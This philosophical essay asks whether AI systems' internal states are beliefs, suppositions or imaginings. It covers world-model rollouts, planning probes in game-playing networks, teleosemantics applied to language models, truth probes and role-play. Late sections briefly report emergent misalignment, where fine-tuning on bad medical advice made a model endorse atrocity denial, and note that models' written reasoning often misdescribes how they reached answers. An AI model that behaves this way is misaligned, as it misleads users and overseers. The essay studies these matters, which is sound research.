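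The parts are less plausibly unsaturated in Dreamer than in the rat, whose offline place cells might each stand for a place without attributing anything to it. A single Dreamer state contains enough to reconstruct a whole scene, with a wall ahead and a door on the left, which makes it more like a description than a name. The actor and the critic also respond to a simulated state as they would to the same state produced by the encoder. The critic estimates the reward to come, and the actor chooses an action. A simulated state therefore has many of the effects that being in the situation would have, which was hard to establish for the rat. The main difference is that the program sends the action to the world model instead of the game. It is therefore the program that keeps the supposition separate from the agent's real behaviour.

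The supposed action also remains to be explained. In a rollout, the robot represents a step forward that it doesn't take, without making a mistake. The representation doesn't seem to be an instruction that the robot failed to carry out either, because the simulation is partly for rejecting bad options. The supposed action only specifies the case for which the world model predicts an outcome.

The robot's starting state, at least, aims at truth, since the robot is 5 metres from the wall and would plan badly if it were wrong about this. But Dreamer's rollouts start from recorded moments, and Dreamer 4's start from moments in other people's games. *DreamTest* (2026) starts rollouts from proposed arrangements of an environment to find out where a trained agent would fail. The environment may never have been in such an arrangement, so the starting state is also a supposition, and it isn't defective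 if no such situation ever occurs.

Chance causes another problem for the conditional reading. DreamerV3's predictor assigns probabilities to possible next states, and the program samples one of those states. Suppose the floor is slippery, so that three steps would leave the robot 2 metres from the wall nine times out of ten and 2.5 metres away once. In a good world model, about one rollout in ten should end at 2.5 metres. If the robot then took the steps and ended up at 2 metres, such a rollout would differ from what happened without the model having made a mistake. The model would be mistaken if half of its rollouts ended at 2.5 metres.

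In cases like this, the standard of truth applies to the probabilities, not to each simulated future. The world model seems to aim at truth about what is likely to follow from what, and to do so by producing futures that don't individually aim at truth. If we said instead that each rollout represents what *might* happen, almost any rollout would be true, including one from a model that got the probabilities badly wrong.

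### Looking for plans inside game-playing networks

The robot's designers gave it a world model and a search method. Researchers have also looked for plans in networks that were given neither. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network trained only by reward to play Sokoban on an 8-by-8 grid. They trained a probe to read from the activations whether the agent would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. Another probe read how the agent would next step onto each square. Both did much better than probes that received only the picture of the board.

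Together, the readings usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some examples, the network began with an obvious route that wouldn't work, then replaced it with a longer one. The plans became more accurate when the agent had to stand still for five steps before moving.

Bush and colleagues tested whether the network used these plans by building levels with a short route and a long one. They changed the activations along the short route to mean "never" and those at the start of the long route to indicate its direction. When the routes were for the agent, it took the long one in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they changed. With random changes of similar size, it did so in 28% to 34%. When the routes were for a box that the agent pushed, it used the long one in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% with random changes.

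Among the copies of the network saved during training, those in which the probes worked well tended to be the ones that benefited from extra computing time. A theory based on functions needs this kind of historical evidence, although a correlation doesn't prove that training preserved the plans because they helped.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined how a network with the same architecture plans. They found 59 groups of units, called channels, that store future moves. For example, a high value at a square in one of these channels means that a box there will move right. When the researchers erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%.

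Connections between the channels extend a route square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. These connections encode how each move changes a position, so they are part of a learned world model. If a route runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and delete its last few steps, which lets another route develop.

A route that the network starts and then deletes resembles the robot's three steps towards the wall. But the evidence for planning is stronger than the evidence for supposing. An active channel makes the agent push a box in a certain direction once the box is there, so the channel's content could be an instruction, and deleting a route could mean withdrawing it. Bush and colleagues also trained their probes to match what the agent went on to do, so a probe that detected a route the network briefly considered and rejected would be scored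 as wrong. A better test would train probes on the results of routes that the agent considers but doesn't take.

Researchers have also found look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, whose network can choose a move in a single pass over the board position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes experiments in which Jenner and colleagues gave the network difficult puzzles and changed its activations for the squares of future moves. These changes had unusually large effects on the move it chose. The same paper argues that learned priors can override the look-ahead, so a network may find a good continuation and still play a different move. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) cautions that the findings in chess and Sokoban are specific to those tasks and cover a limited number of moves.

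### Are these states representations at all?

Ward notes that neuroscientists ascribe content to forward models, which predict the results of movements, and to motor commands and error signals. But philosophers explaining what makes a state a representation have mostly used examples of states that describe the world. Ward proposes that a directive state, which shapes what a system does, is a representation only if it can help bring about an outcome through different behaviours. A state in a monkey's premotor cortex meets this condition if it leads the monkey to grasp objects of many shapes using different finger movements, whereas a spinal neuron that always makes the same muscle contract is just a trigger.

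To push a box to the right, the Sokoban agent has to get to the box's left side, and its route depends on where it is standing. So the network's channels for moving boxes can presumably bring about one outcome through different behaviours, and they seem to meet the condition. The network also has channels for the agent's next move, which look like triggers. Yet Taufeeque and colleagues could change the agent's action in 99.7% of cases with one set of next-move channels and in only 86.3% with the box channels. Being able to control a network through some state is therefore not a good sign that the state is a representation.

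The robot's simulated state doesn't have the function of bringing about what it represents, so Ward's condition doesn't settle its status. It does better on two of the tests for descriptive states that Ward reviews, because it stands in for a real position while the robot reasons about that position, and it can occur when the robot is somewhere else. So there can be good reason to count a simulated state as a representation even if it is neither a description nor an instruction.

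Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* presents a more general challenge. Egan accepts that there are vehicles but argues that their content is an "intentional gloss" that theorists add for their own purposes. The explanation itself consists of the function the system computes, how it computes it, and how its internal states vary with things in the environment. On this view, we could fully explain why the robot turned left by describing its calculations and how they relate to real distances. Saying that a state means "2 metres away" would help us follow the explanation but wouldn't be part of it.

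Egan's view fits much of what researchers do with networks. Calling a channel "box right" helped Taufeeque and colleagues look for the connections that extend a route, and once they understood those connections, they could have dropped the label. Her view also makes it less urgent to choose between "2 metres from a wall" and "two steps from a collision", because each could be the better gloss for a different purpose.

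But theorists can't choose just any gloss, and Egan agrees that a content needs empirical support. The robot is liable to get its ladder stuck if its simulated distance differs from the distance that three steps would really produce, but a difference from its present distance causes no problem. Egan could describe this without mentioning content, but it would still be a fact about the robot and a reason to treat the two kinds of mismatch differently.

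## A language model trained only to predict text

A language model learns by comparing its predictions with what somebody wrote next, whereas the world model in a Dreamer agent learns by comparing its predictions with what happened next in a game. People write down mistakes, lies and stories as well as facts. So if networks get their functions from training, a language model might represent a great deal about the world without any of its representations aiming at truth. Hofweber and colleagues argue that this is true of models trained only on text.

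Developers call this kind of training pre-training. They divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, and gradient descent adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss. Most chatbots also go through fine-tuning, which is later training that makes a model, for example, more helpful or accurate.

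### Why a pre-trained model might have no beliefs

One quick argument that language models have beliefs is that they can answer correctly that Paris is the capital of France, so they know it, and knowing something involves believing it. Hofweber and colleagues reply that people can learn from a thing that knows nothing. We can learn from tracks in the snow which animals have passed, though the snow doesn't know.

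They don't try to settle whether a model's internal states represent the world. Their argument is that the states wouldn't be beliefs even if they did:

1. A state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness, so that it is defective simply because it is false.
2. The standard of correctness for a state inside a machine learning model depends on what the model is supposed to do.
3. A pre-trained language model is only supposed to assign probabilities that match how text continues in its training data.
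4. So a state inside the model is defective if it makes those probabilities worse, but not simply because it is false.
5. So none of the model's states are beliefs.

They apply the same reasoning to a model that develops a world model in order to predict text. A simplified, inaccurate world model might be the most efficient way to learn the data. That world model would be false, but it would be doing what it is supposed to do.

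The loss gives this argument some support. Suppose 90% of the texts that contain a certain sentence complete it with the true word, and 10% complete it with a false one. If the model gives the true word a probability of p and the false word the rest, its average loss is:

−0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p)

Loss computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A model that gives the true word a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of about 0.33 nats. At 0.99 the loss rises to about 0.47, although the model is closer to certainty about the truth. At 0.999 it is 0.69, about the same as if the model treated the two words as equally likely. Training therefore penalises a model for giving the truth a higher probability than the proportion of writers who get it right.

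But these figures concern the model's output, and the argument is about its internal states. Suppose careless writers produced 20% of the texts and got the word wrong half the time, while everyone else always got it right. A model that can detect careless writing can predict the true word with near certainty in the other texts, with almost no loss, and give each word a probability of 0.5 in the careless ones, with a loss of 0.69 nats. Its average loss is then about 0.2 × 0.69 = 0.14 nats, less than half of 0.33. It could do this with one internal state for which word is true and another for how reliable the writer is. Its output would still predict what the writers write, but the model would compute that output partly from which word is true.

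In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams describes a similar possibility. If a prompt suggests a writer who is bad at geography, the model might start from the actual capitals of countries and then shift its answer away from the truth.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that we can't infer from a system's goal how the system achieves it. Evolution favoured whatever helped people pass on their genes, yet people track the truth in some domains. Hofweber and colleagues can accept this, because they already allow that true representations would often help a model predict text. But they deny that this usefulness makes truth a standard of correctness.

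### The frog wasn't selected for truth either

Teleosemanticists have a reason to disagree with Hofweber and colleagues, because teleosemantics derives standards of correctness from this kind of usefulness. Selection favoured the frog's prey-catching system because it fed frogs, and true signals were only a means to that. If we reasoned about the frog as Hofweber and colleagues reason about language models, we would conclude that its signals are defective when they lead to less food, but not simply because they are false. Yet on Millikan's account, a signal that sets off the tongue when there is no food is defective because it is false. Truth is a standard for the signal because we can't explain how the system fed ancestral frogs without mentioning that its signals corresponded to food.

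On this theory, a model's states could aim at truth even though pre-training doesn't reward truth as such. It depends on whether correspondence with the world explains how those states helped the model predict text.

This also makes it hard for a teleosemanticist to accept that the states represent the world but deny that truth is their standard. On Millikan's theory, a descriptive state can represent Warsaw as the capital of Poland only if correspondence with Poland explains its past success. A state that meets this condition is defective if Warsaw isn't the capital.

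Extending the frog's case to language models raises a serious difficulty, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem that Fred Dretske raised about ocean bacteria. Tiny magnets inside these bacteria pull them towards magnetic north and so down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. It is unclear whether the magnets' function is to indicate the mud or just the direction of the magnetic field, since they indicate the mud by indicating the field's direction. The same question arises for the frog, whose signals correspond to patterns of light as well as to food. Millikan's theory has a good answer in the frog's case, because the light doesn't feed the frog.

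For a language model, however, text plays the role that food plays for the frog, because the model's loss depends only on how well it predicts the next token. If every writer called Kraków the capital of Poland, a state that favoured "Warsaw" would increase the loss, even if Warsaw were still the capital. The reasoning that led us to conclude that the frog's signal represents food rather than light therefore seems to imply that the model's states represent only words.

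An example from Paul Pietroski, also reported in the encyclopedia, shows how far a state's content can be from what the state seems to be about. He imagines creatures called kimu. A mutation gives them a brain state that responds to red, and they enjoy being in it. Every morning they climb a hill to see something red, which happens to keep them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of predators and not the colour red, because only the absence of predators helped the kimu survive. Pietroski intends this as an objection, but anyone who accepts the theory should be prepared to find that a state in a language model that responds to facts about Polish geography represents how people write.

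### Warsaw and Strelsau

We could explain a model's success in predicting the last word of "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" by saying that Warsaw is the capital, or by saying that writers usually put "Warsaw" there. Millikan prefers the least detailed explanation, which here is the second, because it leaves out why writers use that word.

However, a single sentence may be a misleading example. Suppose the model uses the same state to predict where a newspaper will place the Polish parliament, where an ambassador will go to live, and which city a traveller will reach by train from Berlin. The right words differ in each case, and covering them all would take a long list of facts about wording. A single fact about Poland explains why these texts fit together. Whether the explanation has to mention Poland may therefore depend on how widely the model uses the state.

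Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, give a general reason to expect models to develop such states. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a model that keeps track of the situation can predict many descriptions of it with fewer parameters than a model that memorises them. Training should therefore favour keeping track of the situation, at least where the texts depend closely enough on what they describe.

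But the same would happen with a fictional country. Anthony Hope's novel *The Prisoner of Zenda* is set in Ruritania, whose capital is Strelsau. A model that learned from enough texts about the novel could use one internal state to predict where the king is crowned, where the trains go and where the palace is. This state would be as efficient as the one about Warsaw, even though it corresponds to no real country. It helps because it corresponds to the world the texts describe.

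If one mechanism handles both countries, its successes have in common that they match the world the text describes, which in texts about Poland is usually the real world. Its states might then have a content like "in the world of this text, the capital is Warsaw". A state with this content aims at truth about the world of the text rather than about Poland, because it would be defective if the text described a world with a different capital.

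A model might also treat the two capitals differently, relying on Warsaw in almost any text that doesn't suggest otherwise but on Strelsau only when there are signs of Hope's novel. If training preserved the wider use of Warsaw because so many writers live in the same world, the real Poland would more plausibly be part of the explanation. To decide this, we would need to know how the model works, not just that it completes both sentences correctly.

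Reading the states as being about the world of a text would also help with a problem about coherence that Hofweber and colleagues raise. People ought not to contradict themselves, partly because the world they learn from contains no contradictions. Hofweber and colleagues think a pre-trained model has no such obligation, because the texts it learns from often contradict one another. But if each state concerns only the text at hand, a model doesn't contradict itself when it predicts one text by a flat-Earther and another by an astronomer.

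Williams has an example that distinguishes the possible contents more clearly. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, hardly anyone hears about it, and nobody retrains the model. "Warsaw" is still the best prediction of what people will write, but it is now the wrong answer to a question about the capital. On Millikan's theory, whether the state is now false depends on how it helped in the past. If explaining its success in training requires the fact that Warsaw was the capital, the state has become false, even though it still predicts text well. If the explanation requires only facts about what people wrote, the move has not made the state false.

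### Two ways for training to involve the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a language model's states have content of their own, or only the content that readers give them. They discuss a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which a very intelligent octopus taps an underwater cable between two islands. It learns the patterns in the messages two castaways send each other, then cuts the cable and replies to them itself. It seems that one of its replies could make sense to a castaway as a message about coconuts without being about coconuts for the octopus, which has only ever encountered signals.

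Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a state is about coconuts only if it carries information about them and selection or learning favoured it for carrying that information. They argue that language models meet the first condition fairly easily, because people who have dealt with coconuts wrote some of the training text. The models' connection to coconuts is indirect, but so is most people's connection to enriched uranium, which they can still think about.

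The requirement about history is harder to meet, but Coelho Mollo and Millière describe two ways training might meet it. The more straightforward is fine-tuning with human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training adjusts the model to produce answers the second network scores highly. If people prefer accurate answers, states that help the model answer accurately will persist for that reason. Hofweber and colleagues agree that this can give a model's states the new goal of being true, and so turn them into beliefs. Williams likewise argues that fine-tuning can select against a false answer because it is false, whereas pre-training selects against it only if it is improbable.

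Jumbly Grindrod objects that it would be odd if a procedure as marginal as fine-tuning determined whether a model had content, when pre-trained models are already so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that content and impressive performance are separate matters, since many simple animals have states with content. This seems right, but their view has a surprising consequence, which they accept. Suppose pre-training alone happened to give one model the same weights that another had after fine-tuning. Any state that owed its content to fine-tuning in the second model would lack that content in the first, although the two models would always produce the same probabilities.

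A bigger problem with this route is that, as Hofweber and colleagues point out, people reward what they *believe* to be true. The comparison with the frog suggests how to deal with this. If raters check the answers or know the subject well, an answer's truth helps explain why they preferred it. If they can't judge, they may prefer whatever sounds convincing, and training would then favour states that track what raters find convincing. So fine-tuning may make truth the standard for a model's states about capital cities but not for its states about obscure points of tax law.

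Hofweber and colleagues mention two other ways for a model's states to acquire truth as a standard. One is to connect the model to a camera so that its states respond to what is in front of it. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more sceptical. They discuss SayCan, a robot whose language model breaks instructions down into simple actions. They conclude that the robot's body adds nothing to what the model's states represent, because nobody trained the language model further on whether the robot's actions succeeded. On a theory based on functions, they are probably right, because a camera or a body changes what a model receives or causes but doesn't by itself change which states training preserves.

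The other way is to pre-train the model on text that people chose because it is true. Hofweber and colleagues say that text that is true by accident wouldn't be enough. That requirement is hard to reconcile with a theory that bases functions on selection. If two developers used the same encyclopedia, one because it was accurate and the other because it was cheap, training would change the weights in the same way and for the same reasons.

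Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively, that ordinary pre-training can sometimes be enough. Their main example is Othello-GPT, whose predicted moves changed when researchers altered its internal record of the board. They conclude that the network's states have the function of tracking the board, because tracking the board is how those states helped the network predict legal moves.

This is good evidence that predicting text can produce more than a memory of which words follow which. But it doesn't help us decide whether a model represents the real world or the world a text describes, because in Othello the list of moves completely determines the board. A made-up list would train the network as well as a record of a real game. By contrast, writers can agree on a city's location and all be wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves say that the pre-training argument probably applies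 only in limited domains, and in a 2026 blog post about their paper they still call it more tentative than the argument from fine-tuning.

The same post raises the possibility that the contents of a model's states don't match human concepts. For example, journalists write "Warsaw denied the report" when they mean that the Polish government denied it. A model might have a single state that represents cities whose names writers also use for governments, and "capital" would be only an approximate translation.

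Some philosophers reject this whole approach. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that organisms achieve grounding by encountering a world that matters to them, and that language coordinates with grounding but doesn't create it. If so, neither kind of training would be enough for grounding. But this is a disagreement about what connects any mind to the world, and it doesn't show that a teleosemanticist should draw a different conclusion about pre-training.

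### What experiments have found

Williams applies Shea's requirements for structural correspondences to language models. The model's later processing must depend on the internal structure, and the model must succeed *because* that structure resembles something in the world. For example, Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that several language models produce similar activations for the names of similar colours. But people also use those names in similar ways, so the models may only be exploiting facts about language.

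Some evidence suggests that processing depends on such structures. Merullo and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts that named France and its capital, then asked for the capital of Poland. At a certain layer, the model added a particular vector, which changed its likely output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same vector during other prompts, it could turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". Often it made the right city more likely without making it the model's answer, and in 37% of cases it had no effect. This suggests that the model uses a general relation between countries and capitals, but it doesn't show whether that relation is between places or between words.

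In a 2023 study, Chen and colleagues trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of cities from the activations of two pre-trained models. When they moved the activations away from a city's correct location, the models became much worse at naming its country. Moving the activations towards the correct location made the models slightly better at it.

Williams points out two limits of this study. The researchers counted an answer as a success if it was true, but a model with only pre-training succeeds by giving probable answers. They also didn't compare real locations with patterns in how writers mention cities together. A better experiment would adjust the activations to fit the real world more closely, then separately adjust them to fit the statistics of text, and see which reduces the model's loss more. It would need examples where the two differ. Australia might be one, if writers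 mention it with Sydney more often than with Canberra.

Other researchers have looked for a state that marks a sentence as true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that such a state should meet, each to some degree, before we call it belief-like:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about things we would expect the model to get right.
- Coherence: it is consistent across rephrasings and logical combinations, so that a sentence and its negation don't both count as true.
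- Uniformity: it works in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on beliefs, to decide what to output.

The studies they discuss, from 2022 to 2024, had mixed results. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that seemed to distinguish true sentences from false ones. But when Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction in activation space that separates true from false could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities, which counts against uniformity. They also tested use by changing activations that supposedly marked a statement as true so that they marked it as false, then checking whether the model became worse at judging statements.

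These tests are hard to improve because researchers need sentences whose truth nobody disputes. Among such sentences, the true ones are also the ones that are easy to verify online and that most Westerners believe, so a probe could be detecting any of these properties. For a model trained on text, this is more than a technical problem, because pre-training rewards the model for predicting what people commonly write.

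Even a state that met all four standards might fail Hofweber and colleagues' test for belief, because the standards concern what a state does now, while the test concerns what it is supposed to do. The standards are still useful to a teleosemanticist, because a state that now improves predictions by being accurate probably helped in the same way during training.

Hofweber and colleagues' own measure of how strongly a model believes something has a similar limitation. They ask the model whether p is the case, and add up the probabilities of all the ways it could agree or disagree:

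credence in p = P(agree) / (P(agree) + P(disagree))

If a pre-trained model gives "yes" a probability of 0.72 and "no" a probability of 0.08, and we ignore other responses, we get a credence of 0.9. But this might just reflect how often people who ask such a question are told "yes". To interpret the number as the strength of a belief, we already need a reason to think the model has beliefs.

### Why these states aren't imaginings

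If Hofweber and colleagues are right, a pre-trained model's representation of Warsaw as the capital of Poland would not be defective even if it were false. The same is true of an imagining, but that isn't enough to show that the model is only imagining that Warsaw is the capital. Desires and the settings of a toaster also lack truth as a standard, and they are not imaginings.

The state about Warsaw also doesn't work the way suppositions seem to. A rat that plans a route doesn't behave as if it had already arrived, but nothing in pre-training requires the model to separate supposing something about Warsaw from taking it to be true. The model uses the state only to predict the next word, and may use it the same way whether the text is a newspaper report or a novel set in Poland.

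A functional theory also has difficulty explaining how the state could represent Poland without aiming at truth, as Hofweber and colleagues describe. If matching Poland explains the state's success, the state represents something about Poland, but truth is then its standard. If matching the text explains its success, the state aims at truth about the text. To represent Poland without aiming at truth, the state would have to get its content from one part of its history and its standard of correctness from another, as with the picture of a unicorn. Hofweber and colleagues' example of a false but efficient world model might work this way. Perhaps a model learned from accurate texts how to represent distances, then applied the same method to a simplified map because this made prediction easier. The map would misrepresent the distances but still perform its function.

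Even this would be more like a useful approximation than an imagining, because the model would use the map in only one way. Someone who imagines being a head chef can also believe that they aren't one, and only the belief affects whether they turn up for work at the restaurant. To find something comparable in a language model, we would have to show that it can rely on a content in one context and, in another, work out what follows from the same content without relying on it.

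## A language model writing fiction or playing a character

To find a language model that works out what follows from a claim without relying on it, one could start with a model that both answers questions and writes stories, as most chatbots do. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that 34% of 573,453 English-language conversations in WildChat, a collection of people's exchanges with language models, involved fiction. The paper counts speculative scenarios and alternate histories as fiction, as well as stories.

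Suppose a fine-tuned model is writing a story and produces the sentence "The dragon landed on the roof." In the story, a farmer in the kitchen below hears the thud and decides that a tree has fallen. The sentence means that a dragon landed on the roof, but the farmer believes something else. What the model's internal states represent is a separate question. To continue the story well, the model presumably has to keep track of both the dragon and the farmer's mistake. But we can't tell from the sentence how it does this, or whether any of its states also represent that there are no dragons.

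### Meaning that comes from the language

An ant that happens to trace a sentence about Nero in the sand hasn't said anything about Nero. Grindrod argues in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that a language model's sentences, unlike the ant's, can be meaningful whether or not the model's internal states have content. The model's words belong to a language that people already use, and it produces them because of how people have used them.

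Grindrod adapts two theories to make this case. Gareth Evans held that each name belongs to a practice, which includes a shared body of information about the thing named. Some people, the producers, deal with the thing directly and can add to the information, while others, the consumers, only draw on it. (Millikan uses the same two words for parts of a mechanism.) Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", but we can still use it to talk about him. Grindrod thinks a language model is a consumer of all the names it uses, because it has stored the information but never deals directly with the things named.

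Millikan's theory of language requires even less of the speaker, because a statement gets its function from the history of its words and grammatical form, not from what the speaker has in mind. Words and grammatical forms persist because they do something useful for both speakers and hearers, which Millikan calls their stabilizing function. The declarative form, used for ordinary statements, has the function of giving hearers true beliefs. It does this through a mapping rule, as the bee dance does, and the rule determines when a statement is true. Grindrod argues that a language model's words belong to the same history, because pre-training has made the model sensitive to the reasons people reuse them. A program that chose each word by looking only at the previous one would miss most of those reasons.

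A speaker's intentions often seem to settle what words mean on a particular occasion, which is a difficulty for this argument. Evans himself thought that a speaker must intend to take part in a particular naming practice, but Grindrod drops this requirement. The difficulty seems manageable for the dragon sentence, because the rest of the story makes it clear that "the roof" means the roof of the farmhouse, whatever the model intended.

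### Stories in the form of statements

The dragon sentence has the form of a statement, but nobody expects readers to believe that a dragon landed on a roof. If the function of that form is to give people true beliefs, almost every sentence in a novel seems to fail to perform its function.

Millikan allows for functions that mostly go unperformed, since most sperm never fertilize an egg. So one could say that the dragon sentence has the usual function of a statement but doesn't perform it. This would preserve the sentence's meaning but give the wrong standard of correctness, because a perfectly good story would be full of failures.

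It is more plausible that storytelling is a convention with its own stabilizing function. Writers keep telling stories and readers keep reading them because readers get something from imagining what the sentences describe. The words still need their ordinary mapping rules, since a reader who thought "roof" meant a river would imagine the wrong thing. A sentence in a story would get its content from the general history of its words, and the standard it is judged by would come from the history of storytelling. The picture of a unicorn seemed to need the same division. Grindrod doesn't discuss fiction, but the argument extends to it naturally, because a model trained on many stories has probably become sensitive to this convention too.

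Fictional names fit less easily into Evans's theory. Suppose the dragon is called Grizel. Nobody can deal with Grizel directly, so the name has no producers in Evans's sense. If we say instead that whoever makes up a character starts the practice of using its name, a model that invents Grizel seems as able to start one as a novelist is. A language model could then introduce a name for an imaginary dragon, though it can only borrow the names of real cities.

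None of this helps us find out what the model's states represent. If a sentence can get its meaning from the language regardless of what produced it, then a meaningful sentence about a dragon isn't evidence that anything inside the model represents a dragon.

### The same proposition, believed or supposed

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) discusses what it would take to read a model's states fully. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that it is raining. An attitude is the stance someone takes toward a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or supposing it. Supposing that it is raining involves the same proposition as believing it, but doesn't by itself lead someone to take an umbrella.

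Chalmers proposes thought logging, a long-term project to build a program that takes the facts about an AI system's computations, and any relevant facts about its surroundings, and lists the system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move would win, and then the goal of making that move. For the model writing the dragon story, we would want to know whether the log should read "believes that a dragon is on the roof", "supposes that a dragon is on the roof", or neither.

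Current methods are better at finding concepts than attitudes. One method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that redescribes a model's activations using a few active units out of millions. Researchers at Anthropic used one to find a unit for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude. A similar unit for dragons might be active whether the model was telling a story about dragons or explaining that they don't exist. Some probes can decode whole propositions. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues, who combined probes for names, for countries and for which name goes with which country to decode the proposition that Greg lives in Italy from a model's activations. But the probes might give the same result if the model were only supposing that he lives there. Chalmers says that probing applies to attitudes like belief and doesn't obviously extend to other attitudes.

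There are two reasons to expect this problem to persist. First, an attitude seems to depend largely on how a system uses a content, so a difference in attitude may not show up in the state that carries the content. In a Dreamer agent, for example, the difference between simulating and acting lies mainly in the surrounding program. Second, to train a probe for supposition, researchers would need examples in which they already knew the model was supposing something. They could use prompts that begin with "Suppose that", but the probe might then learn only to detect that kind of wording. Asking the model to write out its reasoning isn't reliable either because, as Chalmers points out, such reasoning often misdescribes how the model reached its answer.

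### The role-play account

Much of the debate about characters goes back to a 2023 paper by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. According to *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), the 2023 paper proposes that we understand chatbots best in terms of role play, not by attributing mental states to them as we do to people. On this view, a chatbot that says it misses its childhood home is playing a character who would say this.

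This works well for the farmer. But the helpful assistant who answers factual questions may be a character too. Sturgeon and colleagues describe a later proposal by Samuel Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah, called the persona selection model. On this proposal, a language model constantly infers which persona best suits the context. This would result from pre-training, in which models learn to continue a text as its writer would. If a model plays a role both when it answers questions and when it tells stories, one might conclude that it never aims at truth.

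A functional theory doesn't support that conclusion. Suppose a theme park hires an actor to play a medieval guide and will dismiss him if he gives visitors wrong directions. He is playing a role, but his directions are still supposed to be true. Similarly, fine-tuning that rewarded accurate answers could make truth a standard for states that a model uses in the role of the assistant, while the model may have had no comparable training for the role of the farmer. This may be one way to understand a distinction that Sturgeon and colleagues take from another 2025 paper by Chalmers, between a model that merely plays a role and one that has realised it.

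### Truth probes and historical characters

Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether playing a character changes what a model represents as true. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and an unnamed Athenian chronicler. For each character, they wrote false statements the character would have accepted, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light, and false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. They measured the effect with truth probes, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

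With only a description of the character in its prompt, the model identified itself as the character every time. Fine-tuning it on 300 in-character answers had the same effect 98.4% of the time. But this fine-tuning raised scores by only 0.05 for falsehoods that the character would have accepted. When challenged, the model maintained such falsehoods 14.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for true statements that the character would also have accepted. It often retracted a falsehood while staying in character.

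Playing a role affected the model's activations. When the model had only a description of the character, the probe's scores fell for every kind of statement, but least for falsehoods the character would have accepted.

More thorough training had a larger effect. One method trains the model to follow a short statement of the character's outlook, and then trains it on the character's reflections about itself. This raised the scores of the accepted falsehoods by 0.124, and the model defended them 62.3% of the time. The largest change came from fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice, which wasn't meant to create a character. Such training can make a model behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In this model, the scores of falsehoods that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people responsible rose by 0.28.

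### Conversations that reverse the readings

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) obtained a very different result in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with each of the two answers filled in, and trained a probe to distinguish factual answers from non-factual ones. They summarised the readings for a set of questions as follows:

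margin = sum over questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer)

A negative margin means that the probe classifies the answers the wrong way round overall. The margin was negative when the prompt declared that it was opposite day and gave some reversed answers, which suggests that the probe had partly learned to detect which answer the model was supposed to give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore included opposite-day examples when training their later probes.

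Even with these improved probes, some conversations reversed the readings. In one case, the researchers took a script from another model and replayed it to Gemma as if Gemma had taken part. In the script, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Afterwards, the margin was negative for questions about the topic of the conversation but stayed about the same for general science questions. The accuracy of Gemma's own answers fell from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on the general ones. In a script where two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, the readings swung back and forth as the model took each side.

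Lampinen and colleagues, who include Shanahan, think these swings fit role play better than a change in belief. This seems right for the argument between the two copies, since a state that reversed with every turn would hardly be a belief. But they tested only a few conversations, and they measured the model's states after the answer was in place, so they couldn't confirm that those states influence what the model says.

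It isn't clear why the two studies disagree. They used different models and probes, and Gemma was given a whole conversation in which it had apparently already made the strange claims, whereas Llama was given a description or some training. Probes can also react to irrelevant context. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that earlier sentences often changed a probe's output even when they had no bearing on whether a statement was true.

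### Stories, invented cities and false facts

Stories had much less effect than role play in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments. After Gemma had apparently written a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the readings for related questions barely changed. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name changed them somewhat more, but much less than the role-play conversations did.

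This is a good example of what Gendler calls quarantining, since what happened in the story had little effect on later answers. But it doesn't show how the model represents the events while it is writing, because the researchers asked their questions after the story had ended. In the conversations, the model was arguably still playing the role, so a fair comparison would require readings taken halfway through a story.

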